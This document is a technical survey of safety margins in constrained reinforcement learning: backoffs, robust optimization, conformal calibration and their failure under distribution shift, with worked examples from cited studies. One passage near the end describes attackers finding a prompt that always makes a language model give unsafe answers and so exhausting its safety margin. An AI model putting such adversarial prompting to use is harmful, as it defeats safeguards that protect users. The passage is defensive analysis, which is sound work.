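The guarantee is practical for choosing from a list, but not for training a neural network from scratch. When the possible decisions form a continuous range, Luedtke and Ahmed tighten the permitted rate and also tighten the constraint by a small amount, γ. They also assume that a small change in the decision has a limited effect on the constraint. The required sample then grows in proportion to the number of adjustable parameters. A network with a million parameters would need about 150 billion episodes if the gap were one percentage point and γ were a thousandth of the largest possible effect on the constraint. A developer would do better to train the network by other means and use the sample only to choose among the finished models.

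### Finding the margin by retraining

Changing the training limit by 5 doesn't necessarily change the final cost by 5. Slightly tightening a limit that was too loose to matter may have no effect, and a biased cost estimate or a slow multiplier can change along with the policy. In Tetteh and Fleming's race-car experiments, a limit 10 lower came with an average cost only about 7 lower, though that comparison rested on very few runs. The spread may also change, because a retrained model acts differently and encounters different situations.

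Petsagkourakis and colleagues retrain the policy for every backoff they try. Their simulated bioreactor grows cyanobacteria that make phycocyanin, a blue pigment. A neural network adjusts the light and the nitrate inflow over 12 intervals, and its reward depends mainly on the final pigment concentration. The nitrate concentration must stay below 800 milligrams per liter, and the ratio of pigment to biomass must not exceed 1.1%. Growth rates and starting conditions vary between batches.

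They require both limits to hold throughout the batch in 99% of batches. Meeting each limit 99% of the time at each interval would not be enough. With two limits and 12 intervals there are 24 chances to fail, and if these were independent, 21% of batches would fail somewhere. The algorithm therefore checks the worst moment of each simulated batch:

1. It trains a policy with no backoffs.
2. It simulates batches under that policy. For each limit and each interval, the first backoff is the distance between the average and a high percentile of the simulated values. This plays the same role as z × σ, but it comes from the simulated distribution instead of an assumed normal one.
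3. It multiplies the backoffs for each limit by a factor, retrains the policy, and simulates again to see how many batches stay within both limits. It starts by trying five sets of factors.
4. It fits a statistical model to the results, uses it to pick the next factors to try, and retrains. It repeats this step until the result is close enough to the target.

Each new policy starts from the previous one, which reduces the computation needed for retraining. In the paper's examples, the search took at most 13 iterations.

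The target applies to a lower confidence bound, not to the share of simulated batches that succeed. The bound is the lowest true success rate consistent with the simulation results at 99% confidence. With 1,000 simulated batches, the bound reaches 99% if at most two fail, and falls just short if three fail. A policy must therefore succeed in at least 99.8% of simulations to meet a 99% target, which adds a small probability margin to the backoff. The search tries to bring the bound as close to 99% as possible, so it also moves away from unnecessarily large backoffs.

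The search weakens the confidence level because it tests many policies and stops when one passes. If it tests 18 policies, each with a 1% chance of passing wrongly, the chance that at least one does so could be as high as 18%. Testing the final policy on a fresh set of simulated batches would restore the intended confidence.

The table includes results for a second version of the bioreactor, in which the policy was trained on a statistical model fitted to data from only eight batches. It also includes two experiments from *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020). In that paper, Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues used backoffs with Q-learning, a method that learns to predict the future reward of each action, and trained separate networks to predict the worst violation still to come. Their chemical reactor must stay below 420 kelvin for safety and within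 its capacity of 800 liters.

| Experiment | Target: batches within all limits (%) | Achieved without backoffs (%) | Achieved with backoffs (%) | Product without backoffs | Product with backoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petsagkourakis and colleagues, bioreactor with known equations | 99 | 51 | 100 | 0.167 | 0.163 |
| Petsagkourakis and colleagues, bioreactor learned from data | 95 | 24 | 97 | 0.171 | 0.153 |
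| Pan and colleagues, bioreactor | 99 | 18 | 99 | 0.169 | 0.166 |
| Pan and colleagues, chemical reactor | 90 | 56 | 91 | 680 | 532 |

Without backoffs, between 44% and 82% of batches broke a limit. Adding backoffs let all four policies meet their targets in simulation, but the product fell by 2.4% in the first experiment and by 22% in the chemical reactor. Part of this loss was product that the policies without backoffs had made by breaking the limits.

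Pan and colleagues aimed for the measured share of successful batches instead of a lower bound on the true share, which makes their bioreactor result less certain. Four failures in 400 simulated batches is a measured failure rate of 1%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 2.3%. They mention the lower bound as an alternative.

A developer can use the same approach to choose a training limit for a robot. Suppose runs must average a cost of 20, and five runs trained to a limit of 25 average 27. Lowering the limit by 7, to 18, should be enough if cost falls by as much as the limit does. If the retrained runs average 22 instead, cost fell by only 5 when the limit fell by 7, so removing the last 2 should require lowering the limit by about 2.8 more, to 15.2. Pan and colleagues adjust their backoffs with Broyden's method, which extends this kind of step to several limits at once.

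Results vary from run to run, so these steps are unreliable when each rests on only a few runs. With a standard deviation of 3 and five runs at each limit, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 1.9. The measured fall of 5 is compatible with a true fall from about 1 to 9. The developer may need to do more runs, or to train at several limits and fit a curve to the results. For a model that takes weeks to train, neither may be practical.

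Simulated batches are easy to produce, but a backoff calculated from them covers only the variation in the simulator. Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* that earlier backoff methods ignored differences between the simulator and the real plant, and that reinforcement learning can exploit a simulator's errors. Their method learns a model of the plant from data and bases the backoffs on the uncertainty of that model's predictions. The margin is therefore wider where the data provide little information about how the plant will behave.

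## What margin is needed when deployment may differ from training?

A margin calculated from repeated training runs covers only the random variation between them. If deployment conditions differ from training, the costs of all runs can rise together, and the developer needs a further margin to cover that rise. Suppose runs trained on dry floors to a limit of 20 have average costs centered on 20, with a standard deviation of 3, so about 5% of them exceed the required limit of 25. If wet floors at deployment add 6 to every run's average cost, the costs center on 26 and 63% of runs exceed the limit. Training a thousand more seeds on dry floors would give a more precise estimate of the standard deviation but would not help estimate the increase caused by wet floors.

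Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured a shift of this kind in simulated diabetes treatment. They used eight algorithms to train policies that recommend insulin doses and meals. They trained each policy on one simulated patient, then tested it on others. The table gives the average and spread of the risk index, which rises when blood sugar is dangerously low or high.

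| Algorithm | Training patient | New patients | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 4.09 ± 0.65 | 5.72 ± 1.02 | +1.62 |
| CUP | 3.27 ± 0.79 | 5.88 ± 1.42 | +2.61 |
| FOCOPS | 3.50 ± 0.14 | 6.27 ± 0.20 | +2.77 |
| CRPO | 4.12 ± 0.76 | 6.14 ± 0.53 | +2.03 |
| PCPO | 20.34 ± 0.33 | 19.97 ± 0.33 | −0.37 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4.07 ± 0.95 | 6.23 ± 0.58 | +2.16 |
| RCPO | 4.70 ± 1.51 | 6.40 ± 0.62 | +1.70 |
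| TRPO-Lagrangian | 4.80 ± 0.88 | 6.60 ± 0.39 | +1.79 |

Kwon and colleagues give a risk index below 5 as an example of a safety requirement. Seven of the eight algorithms met it on the training patients, but all seven exceeded 5 on new patients. The eighth, PCPO, had never learned to control blood sugar. On the training patients, FOCOPS looked the most reliable of the seven. It had the smallest spread, and its average was below 5 by more than ten times that spread, but its index rose the most on the new patients. Training episodes lasted one simulated day and test episodes lasted seven, which may have contributed to the increases.

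The margin for a shift adds directly to the margin for run-to-run variation. In the wet-floor example, the developer needs a margin of 6 for the floor and 4.9 for 95% of runs to comply, which gives a training limit of 14.1. Combining the two as if they were independent random errors gives a margin of only √(6² + 4.9²), or 7.7, and 28% of runs would then exceed the deployment limit. The training limit of 14.1 assumes the floor still adds 6 after retraining, which the developer would have to check.

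### Meeting the limit in the worst case

The developer rarely knows the size of the shift in advance. Robust optimization replaces that single number with a set of conditions, U, that deployment might bring. The policy must meet the limit under all of them:

C(π, u) ≤ 25 for every condition u in U

This is the same as requiring the highest of these costs to be at most 25. The developer doesn't have to say how likely each condition is. Training on a random mixture of conditions is weaker, because easy conditions can then offset hard ones. If a robot has an average cost of 22 on dry days and 45 on wet days, and one day in ten is wet, its overall average is 24.3, which meets the limit even though its wet-day average is 20 above it.

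For a simple linear constraint, the margin follows directly. Suppose a robot's average cost is a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ, where xⱼ is the number of times it crosses patch j of the floor and aⱼ is the cost per crossing. The developer has an estimate, āⱼ, of each cost and knows that the true value is within rⱼ of it. NEOS Guide's *Robust Optimization* gives the general rule, which is to replace the uncertain sum with its largest possible value. Since no xⱼ is negative, the sum is largest when every cost is at the top of its range, so the requirement becomes

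ā₁x₁ + … + āₙxₙ + (r₁x₁ + … + rₙxₙ) ≤ 25

The part in parentheses is the margin. If the robot crosses 100 patches once each, and each patch's cost is uncertain by 0.1, the margin is 10 and the estimated cost can be at most 15. A robot that avoids the most uncertain patches needs a smaller margin, so robust optimization may favor a longer route through familiar ground.

It is unlikely that all 100 estimates are wrong by the full amount in the same direction. *The Price of Robustness* (Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, 2004) therefore lets the developer choose how many estimates, Γ, may be wrong by that much at once. The margin is then the sum of the Γ largest values of rⱼxⱼ, which is the full 10 when Γ = 100 and zero when Γ = 0.

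The limit holds with certainty if at most Γ costs differ from their estimates. If more of them do, it will probably still hold. When the errors are independent and equally likely to fall on either side of the estimates, the chance of exceeding the limit is at most

exp(−Γ² / (2n))

For 100 patches and a permitted failure rate of 2%, Γ must be 28. This reduces the margin from 10 to 2.8, so the estimated cost can be as high as 22.2. The required Γ grows with the square root of n, so the more uncertain quantities there are, the smaller the margin is as a fraction of the full one. With 10,000 of them, it is less than 3%. This formula allows no reduction when there are seven or fewer.

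The smaller margin depends on patches becoming slippery independently. Rain makes every patch slippery at once, so it can add the full 10 to the cost, and a margin of 2.8 would fail on every rainy day. A developer who expects shared causes like this should include them in the set as separate conditions.

### Training a policy for the worst case

Applying this idea to reinforcement learning may mean giving up the Lagrange multiplier. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a limit covers a set of conditions, the multiplier problem and the original problem can have different solutions. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same can happen with a limit on the highest cost in an episode.

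In their example, a policy can stop at any step, for a reward of 4 and no cost, or continue, for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5. The expected peak cost can be at most 0.4. Among policies that use the same probabilities at every step, the best one within this limit continues 80% of the time. With later rewards counting for less, it earns about 26 in total, compared with 80 for always continuing and 4 for always stopping. Whatever multiplier is used to weight the cost, one of these two extremes scores higher than the 80% policy, so the multiplier pushes training toward one of them.

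Ma and colleagues' method, RRPO, estimates the worst-case cost and reward directly. If the worst-case cost is over the limit, the next update reduces it. Otherwise the update tries to improve the worst-case reward, and the method keeps the best compliant policy found so far. In a grid world, a non-robust method learned the shortest route, which was risky when the floor became slippery, while RRPO took a longer, safer one. In another task, a car had to climb out of a valley without going too fast. When gravity was 20% stronger, RRPO had a much lower cost than the non-robust method.

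RRPO's proof allows a small violation that grows with the size of the set. A developer who widens the set to cover more conditions may therefore need an additional margin.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues trained policies to balance a pole on a cart that had to stay near the center of its track. In the test, gravity varied at random, with a standard deviation four times as large as in the varied-gravity training. The policy trained for varied gravity had a peak cost of zero, while one trained with a multiplier under normal gravity broke the limit. A third policy, trained under normal gravity with their new objective, also stayed within the limit, so the objective may have mattered more than the preparation for varied gravity.

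Violation rates under new conditions can also be misleading by themselves, because they don't measure how large the violations are. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two methods on test tasks with a simulated Ant robot. One exceeded its cost budget in 18% of episodes and the other in 36%, but the average excess over all episodes was about 2.2 for both. When the first method exceeded its budget, it therefore did so by about twice as much on average.

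### Margins that grow with the planning horizon

Small errors in a model of the environment can add up. A predictive controller, of the kind used in chemical plants, plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again. Its predictions become less reliable further ahead, so robust versions apply a stricter limit to later steps, which control engineers call constraint tightening.

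Suppose a reactor must stay below 420 kelvin, and at each step its temperature may rise by up to 1 kelvin more than the model predicts. After k steps the prediction can be k kelvin too low. The planned temperature must therefore stay below 419 at the first step and 410 at the tenth. If the controller can correct half of the accumulated error at each step, the error after k steps is at most

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + (1/2)^(k−1)

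which never reaches 2. A margin of 2 kelvin is then enough, however far ahead the controller plans.

Independent random errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum grows only with the square root of k, but a change in the environment tends to shift the cost in the same direction at every step. In a Safety Gym episode of 1,000 steps, a change that makes an additional 0.6% of the steps unsafe adds 6 to the cost, as much as the wet floor did.

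### Guarding against nearby distributions

Distributionally robust optimization guards against a set of probability distributions instead of a set of fixed conditions. Kandel and Moura (2020), in *Safe Wasserstein Constrained Deep Q-Learning*, use it to set a margin that shrinks as a system learns. One network predicts future constraint violations, and training counts any state within an offset, q, of the limit as a violation. They recalculate the offset during training:

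1. They collect the network's errors, measured as the difference between each prediction and a revised prediction made one step later.
2. They consider every distribution within a distance ε of the observed errors. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other.
3. They find the smallest offset for which none of these distributions has more than a permitted probability, η, of an error beyond it.

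The distance depends on the number of observed errors, ℓ:

ε = D × √((2/ℓ) × ln(1/(1 − β)))

where D is the width of the range in which errors can fall and β is the desired confidence that the true distribution is within the distance. Their first experiment used D = 0.2 volts, β = 98% and η = 2%. With 1,000 errors, ε would be 0.018 volts.

A guarantee of this kind can require a lot of data. Moving 2% of the probability from zero to a distance q changes the distribution by 0.02 × q. If all distances are in volts, an ε of 0.018 would allow errors of up to 0.88 volts, far beyond the possible range, so the offset would be the largest allowed. Reducing the offset to 0.05 volts would take at least 313,000 observed errors.

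Kandel and Moura tested the method on simulated battery charging, with a voltage limit of 3.6. Over ten runs, excluding the first episode of each, 3 of 240 episodes (1.25%) broke the limit. This is below the 2% target, although at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 3.2%. In a more detailed battery simulation with a target of 5%, violations occurred in 4.82% of time steps. The comparison method, an ordinary Q-learning network with a penalty for violations, did much worse in the first experiment. But it had neither the offset nor the separate network for predicting violations, so the comparison doesn't show how much the offset contributed.

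Kandel and Moura also acknowledge that their method cannot handle a changing environment, because old data would no longer describe it. The formula for ε has the same limitation. It covers only the uncertainty from having a limited sample of the training environment, so ε shrinks toward zero as ℓ grows. If an aging battery raises every error by 0.02 volts, the distribution moves by 0.02 however many old errors the developer has collected. To cover such a change, the developer has to set a minimum distance based on knowledge of how batteries age.

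### Limits that are unknown or that tighten over time

Sometimes the required limit itself is uncertain, as when a self-driving car enters a country with unfamiliar traffic rules. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) estimates the limit from observations and trains to a pessimistic version of it. For a limit on cost, the pessimistic version is the estimate minus a confidence width, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations.

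The width can be large at first. For a problem with 100 states, four actions and 10,000 episodes of ten steps each, Zuo and He's formula at 95% confidence gives about 91/√N, where N is the number of times an action has been observed in a given state and step. The limit is between 0 and 10, so the first 82 observations do not narrow that range. Reducing the width to 1 takes about 8,200 observations. Zuo and He prove that total violations and total lost reward both grow no faster than roughly the square root of the number of episodes. They also find that pessimistic limits reduce both violations and reward, but they report no experiments.

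The estimate uses only the most recent episodes, a fixed share of the total, so that it can follow changes, but it still lags behind them. Suppose it uses the latest half of all episodes, and the true limit drops from 25 to 20 after episode 1,000. At episode 1,500, a third of the data still comes from before the change, so the estimate is 21.7. The confidence width doesn't account for this error, because its formula assumes that the true limit is constant.

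Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tightens a limit before conditions change. A network forecasts how far conditions will move, and the method divides this by the largest change from which the system has usually recovered safely in the past. If the ratio, ρ, is above 1, the limit on the predicted risk of each action becomes

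normal limit − λ × (ρ − 1)

where λ here sets how strongly the limit reacts. With a normal limit of 0.5 and λ = 0.2, a forecast change 1.5 times as large as the system can handle lowers the limit to 0.4.

The paper also gives an upper bound of α + L × δ on the violation probability after conditions change by δ, where α is the probability before the change and L measures how sensitive safety is to conditions. The probability margin needed is therefore L × δ. If the permitted violation rate is 2% and a change could add 1 percentage point, the developer should train to a limit of 1%. L is hard to know before the change.

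In a simulated highway merge with changing traffic, the method reduced violations in the 1,000 steps after a change from 6.9% to 4.4%, averaged over ten seeds. But traffic changed about every other step, so each of these periods included about 500 further changes, and the result is weak evidence of how well the method recovers from a single change. Tomashevskiy did not report driving performance or test a limit that was always tighter, so the benefit of forecasting remains unclear. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a larger improvement on four driving tasks. Adjusting the limit to the remaining safety budget cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%, but this comparison was also with a system that had no safety filter.

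Kwon and colleagues apply a fixed margin to predictions for each patient. Their filter penalizes actions predicted to take blood sugar below 80 milligrams per deciliter, which is 10 above the danger threshold of 70. If the predictions are at most 10 too high with probability 1 − α, any action that passes the filter keeps blood sugar at 70 or above with at least that probability. The filter lowered FOCOPS's average risk index to 4.53 for new patients with type 1 diabetes. For type 2, the index remained above 5, at 5.88 with an insulin pump and 5.10 without one.

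The guarantee is incomplete even if the predictions are good. The filter makes risky actions less likely but doesn't rule them out, and its predictive check switches off when blood sugar is between 60 and 80, where it tended to overreact.

### Conditions outside the set

Robust methods give no protection against conditions the developer left out of the set. Choosing the set from past data assumes that future conditions will resemble past ones, but *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a change in conditions can invalidate what a system has learned about which actions are safe. Forecasting doesn't remove the problem, since the safety arguments in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) hold only if the constraints are correct and the forecasts are good.

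Adversaries make a mismatch between training and deployment worse because they look for conditions the developer missed. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) acknowledges that its method does not eliminate the risk from adversarial conditions or hazards missing from the model. Language models routinely face adversarial conditions, since users can try many prompts and share the ones that work.

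Suppose a language model is allowed to give unsafe answers to at most 2% of prompts, and a developer trains it to a limit of 1%. If attackers find a prompt that always produces an unsafe answer, they use up the whole margin once that prompt makes up about 1% of traffic. At 10% of traffic, the unsafe share is 10.9%. The developer could not have predicted this from more training runs or more ordinary test prompts, because the attackers choose their prompts after seeing how the model behaves.

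The developer could require the model to meet the limit for every possible mixture of prompts. The worst mixture consists entirely of the worst prompt, so this would turn a limit on the average into a limit on each prompt. Dai and colleagues considered a similar requirement too difficult for Safe RLHF.

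## What does a conformal guarantee say about one trained model?

A conformal method with a 90% guarantee may give a particular model less than 90%. The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected, and with 100 calibration cases the true figure is below 90% about 45% of the time. Choosing a slightly higher threshold gives a guarantee that very probably holds for the set actually collected. Either guarantee can fail if the model changes after calibration, as it does when a developer keeps training it.

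### From prediction errors to a margin

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s. It sets a threshold from held-out data without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. Suppose a learned cost model predicts the cost of an episode before it begins, and a robot should start only if the cost will be at most 25. The developer then proceeds as follows:

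1. Set aside 100 episodes that the cost model did not see in training. These are the calibration data.
2. Give each episode a score, here its actual cost minus its predicted cost. A high score means that the model badly underestimated the cost.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 91st as the threshold, q.
4. Add q to each new prediction before comparing it with the limit.

If q is 4, the robot starts only when the predicted cost is at most 21, so the margin is 4. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) likewise describes calibration in control problems as choosing a safety margin directly from held-out prediction errors.

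The threshold is the 91st calibration score because a new episode's score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in a ranking that includes it. The chance that it is no higher than the threshold is therefore at least 91/101, or 90.1%. With n calibration cases and a permitted failure rate of α, the threshold's rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee holds even if the cost model is poor, but a poor model makes larger errors and so needs a larger margin.

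The guarantee covers all episodes together, including those the robot doesn't start. At most 10% of episodes both pass the check and exceed the limit. If only 20% of episodes pass, up to half of those could exceed it. Some researchers therefore calibrate only on unsafe cases. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a robot switches to a fallback controller when an action seems likely to spill a bottle. The threshold for switching comes from actions that did cause spills, so the robot accepts a spill-causing action with probability at most α. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) calibrates a constraint classifier in a similar way and uses the result to tighten a planner's constraint.

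Failures may also fall mostly on one group. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, a method always works for 90% of people and never works for the other 10%, yet it still has 90% coverage. A developer who knows the groups in advance and has enough data from each can calibrate a separate threshold for each group.

### An average over calibration sets

Coverage is the share of new cases whose score is at or below the threshold. If the developer collected another 100 episodes, the 91st score would be different, and so would the coverage. The 90% guarantee applies only to the average coverage over all such sets.

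The binomial distribution gives the chance that one set falls short. Consider the true 90th percentile, the value that 90% of all possible scores fall below. Coverage is under 90% when the threshold is lower than this percentile. Since the threshold is the 91st smallest score, that happens when at least 91 of the 100 calibration scores fall below the percentile. Each score does so with probability 0.9, so the chance is

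P(Binomial(100, 0.9) ≥ 91) = 45%

If scores are independent and never tie, the coverage of the k-th smallest of n scores follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) sets out. For the 91st of 100, the distribution is Beta(91, 10), with a mean of 90.1% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. About one calibration set in 18 gives coverage below 85%.

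To be 95% confident of at least 90% coverage, the developer needs a rank k for which P(Binomial(100, 0.9) ≥ k) is at most 5%. This probability is 5.8% for the 95th score and 2.4% for the 96th, so the developer should use the 96th. Its average coverage is 96/101, so the developer has to aim for about 95% coverage on average to be confident of at least 90%. If the 96th error in the example is 6, the margin rises from 4 to 6.

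| Calibration cases | Usual rank | Chance that coverage is below 90% | Standard deviation of coverage (percentage points) | Rank for 95% confidence | Average coverage at that rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46th | 43% | 4.1 | 49th | 96.1% |
| 100 | 91st | 45% | 3.0 | 96th | 95.0% |
| 200 | 181st | 47% | 2.1 | 188th | 93.5% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 48% | 0.9 | 916th | 91.5% |

More data makes the usual threshold's shortfall smaller, but not less likely. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 cases, which typically give coverage between 88% and 92%. A lower permitted failure rate requires more data. At 2%, the usual method requires at least 49 cases, and 95% confidence requires at least 149. The higher rank is a tolerance bound on prediction errors, like the earlier bound that required 59 runs.

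### Limiting an average cost

Coverage counts failures without regard to their size. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to the expected value of a loss, such as the average cost of an episode. The developer needs a setting, λ, that makes the system more cautious as it rises. It could control how readily a filter overrides risky actions. The method picks the least cautious setting for which

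(n × average loss on the calibration data + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is now the limit on the expected loss and B is the largest loss possible. In effect, the method treats the next case as if it will be the worst one possible.

If a robot can incur a cost of at most 1,000 per episode and its average cost must not exceed 25, this creates a margin that shrinks as the number of calibration episodes grows. With 100 episodes, their average cost must be at most 15.25, which is 9.75 below the limit. With 1,000 episodes, the average can be as high as 24.0, and with 39 it would have to be zero.

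This guarantee is again an average over calibration sets. In a test on medical images, Angelopoulos and colleagues allowed a model to miss at most 10% of the pixels showing a growth, on average. Over 1,000 random splits, each with 1,000 calibration images, the share missed had a mean of 9.87% and a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If those results were normally distributed, the model missed more than 10% in about 45% of the splits. Some of the spread comes from measuring each result on only 781 images.

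The method also requires that more caution never increases the loss in any individual case. A robot could easily violate this, for example by braking for one obstacle and being hit by another. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B. They instead replace the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but may require far more caution than necessary.

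*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the losses first. The method starts from the most cautious setting and relaxes it as long as the average, with the same allowance for a worst case, stays within the limit. The expected loss can then exceed the limit by a small amount, which depends on how quickly the loss changes with the setting and how much one calibration case can change the chosen setting. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) uses a similar notion of stability.

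Prinster and colleagues tested this on medical answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. They used an existing dataset that divides each answer into claims and marks which are false. Their method removed claims with low confidence scores and limited the average share of the remaining claims that were false. That share can rise as the filter gets stricter, because the filter sometimes removes true claims. On average over 25 random splits, the method kept this share at or below every limit they tried. It also retained at least as many true claims as the more cautious remedy.

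### A guarantee for the chosen setting

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, provide a guarantee for the setting that the developer actually chooses. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, its true risk is at most α. An earlier method, risk-controlling prediction sets, gives the same kind of guarantee but requires the risk to fall steadily as caution increases. *Learn then Test* drops that requirement by treating each setting as a hypothesis to test:

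1. List the settings before looking at the calibration data, with those most likely to be safe first.
2. For each setting, assume that its risk is above α and calculate a p-value. This bounds the chance of seeing a result at least as good if the assumption were true.
3. Accept settings in order while the p-value is at most δ, and stop at the first failure.
4. Choose any accepted setting, such as the one that performs best.

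Suppose α and δ are both 5% and the developer observes 200 episodes at each setting. If four episodes are unsafe, the p-value is P(Binomial(200, 0.05) ≤ 4), or 2.6%, and the setting passes. A fifth unsafe episode would raise the p-value to 6.2%, and the setting would fail.

Testing in a fixed order avoids a penalty for trying many settings. An unsafe setting can be chosen only if the first unsafe one on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. If the developer tested ten settings in no particular order and divided δ equally among them, each would need a p-value of 0.5% or less, which allows only two unsafe episodes. However, with a fixed order, a failure early in the list prevents the developer from trying the settings after it.

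### Training changes the data

All the conformal guarantees above assume that the calibration cases and the new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent cases from the same source satisfy this. The assumption is reasonable if a developer finishes training a robot and then collects calibration episodes from it under deployment conditions. The margin then fits that robot, whether its training run was lucky or unlucky, but a robot from another run needs its own calibration.

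The assumption fails when the developer uses the margin to change the policy. A different policy visits different states, where the cost model may make larger errors. Recalibrating gives a new margin, which changes the policy again.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a conformal margin makes a safe system unsafe. A controller must keep a position, x, at or above zero, but its model has the direction of control wrong, so a push meant to raise x lowers it. The calibration policy always pushed gently in the direction that would lower x according to the model, and x stayed safe every time. The model's errors on those data gave a margin of about 1.34. With this margin, the safety filter reversed the push in order to raise x, and x fell below zero in every case. By the paper's formula,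 the same filter with no margin would have kept x safe.

A similar error occurred in simulated drones. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) calibrated a filter's margin to cover 95% of its model's errors under the policy that collected the data. On policies produced by reinforcement learning, coverage fell as low as 3% for the drones and 0.2% for a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah. The drones' collection policy had varied its actions so little that the model could not separate their effects from those of the drone's state. The model got the direction of the effect wrong for one of the four motors.

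Recalibrating on a new policy's data restored coverage in the experiments, but the margins grew by a factor of 5 to 13. The drones no longer had enough spare control to meet the altitude margins reliably. Collecting the original data with more varied actions worked better. Median coverage rose to between 88% and 96% on the drone tasks, but was still only 53% on HalfCheetah.

### Allowing for the next policy

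If the developer can bound how much a policy update changes the model's errors, the margin can include that change in advance. Let r be the current margin and q the threshold calculated from fresh data under the current policy. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that changing the margin by one unit increases any error by at most κ. The next margin, r′, must then satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ × |r′ − r|

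If r is 8, q is 5 and κ is 0.3, the smallest suitable margin is 5.7. The extra 0.7 allows for the change in behavior when the margin drops from 8 to 5.7.

The test used a simulated robot in a maze, with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage was 66.8% with a margin calibrated once, 87.2% with a margin recalculated after every update but without the extra allowance, and 99.8% with the allowance included. The change in policy lowered coverage by more than the gap between 87.2% and the 90% target suggests. The paper's formula for 95% confidence sets the threshold at the 198th smallest of 200 scores, which would average 98.5% coverage if the policy stayed the same. The exact binomial calculation requires only the 188th.

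The robot never collided under any of the three margins, so low coverage did not make it unsafe. An error larger than the margin matters only when the robot is close to the limit. In Kushwaha and Biron's drone experiments, at most 3% of steps were that close. HalfCheetah was that close on 99% of steps. The margin covered 95% of errors on those steps, but 28% of episodes still broke the speed limit.

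An earlier study, *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025), simulated a car near a pedestrian who reacts to it. Coverage fell to nearly zero with a fixed margin but stayed at the 90% target with the allowance. In a second simulation, with drones, even the simpler methods avoided all collisions. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so their behavior barely changed when the policy did.

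κ is hard to find. The theoretical bound grows exponentially with episode length, so it may be too large to be useful for long tasks. Estimating κ from data gives a smaller value but adds another chance of error.

Another option is to adjust the margin continuously. Kushwaha and Biron raise it by 0.95 of a small step after each error it fails to cover and lower it by 0.05 of a step after each one it covers, so it settles where it fails to cover about 5% of errors. When they adjusted the margin this way during training on HalfCheetah, the final policies exceeded the speed limit on 0.0% of steps, compared with 72.3% when the margin stayed fixed. But the rule controls only the long-run rate of uncovered errors, not the chance that a given episode is unsafe.

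Guarantees for single steps are also hard to extend to whole episodes. To keep the chance of a miss anywhere in 1,000 steps below 5%, a simple bound requires the chance at each step to be no more than 0.005%. A conformal threshold at that level needs at least 19,999 calibration cases. Kushwaha and Biron avoided this by judging whole episodes, using the fixed-order testing of *Learn then Test*. They froze each trained policy and tried margins from eight times the original down to zero, running 300 new episodes at each. Each margin was tested on its own episodes, so the results include its effect on behavior.

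With α and δ both at 5%, a margin passed if at most eight of its 300 episodes were unsafe. This test certified a margin for 68 of 80 policies. In 200 further episodes per policy, the highest violation rate among the certified policies was 4.0%. The certificates apply only to the conditions tested. When the drones in the 3D tasks were made 5% heavier, the policies trained with one of the two learning algorithms broke a protected limit in every episode.

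### Limiting how far the policy moves

Prinster and colleagues start from a policy that is already safe enough and use its data to decide how far a new policy may depart from it. They can do this because the developer knows how likely each policy is to take any action. If the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to take an action, each calibration case with that action counts three times. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) uses similar weights when its calibration data come from a different policy.

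The method caps the probability of each action at β times its probability under the safe policy, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the safe policy takes a risky shortcut 1% of the time and the new policy would take it 60% of the time. With β = 5, the shortcut's probability is capped at 5%, and rescaling raises it to 11%. If the shortcut is unsafe half the time and the other route is always safe, the violation rate is 5.6% instead of 30%.

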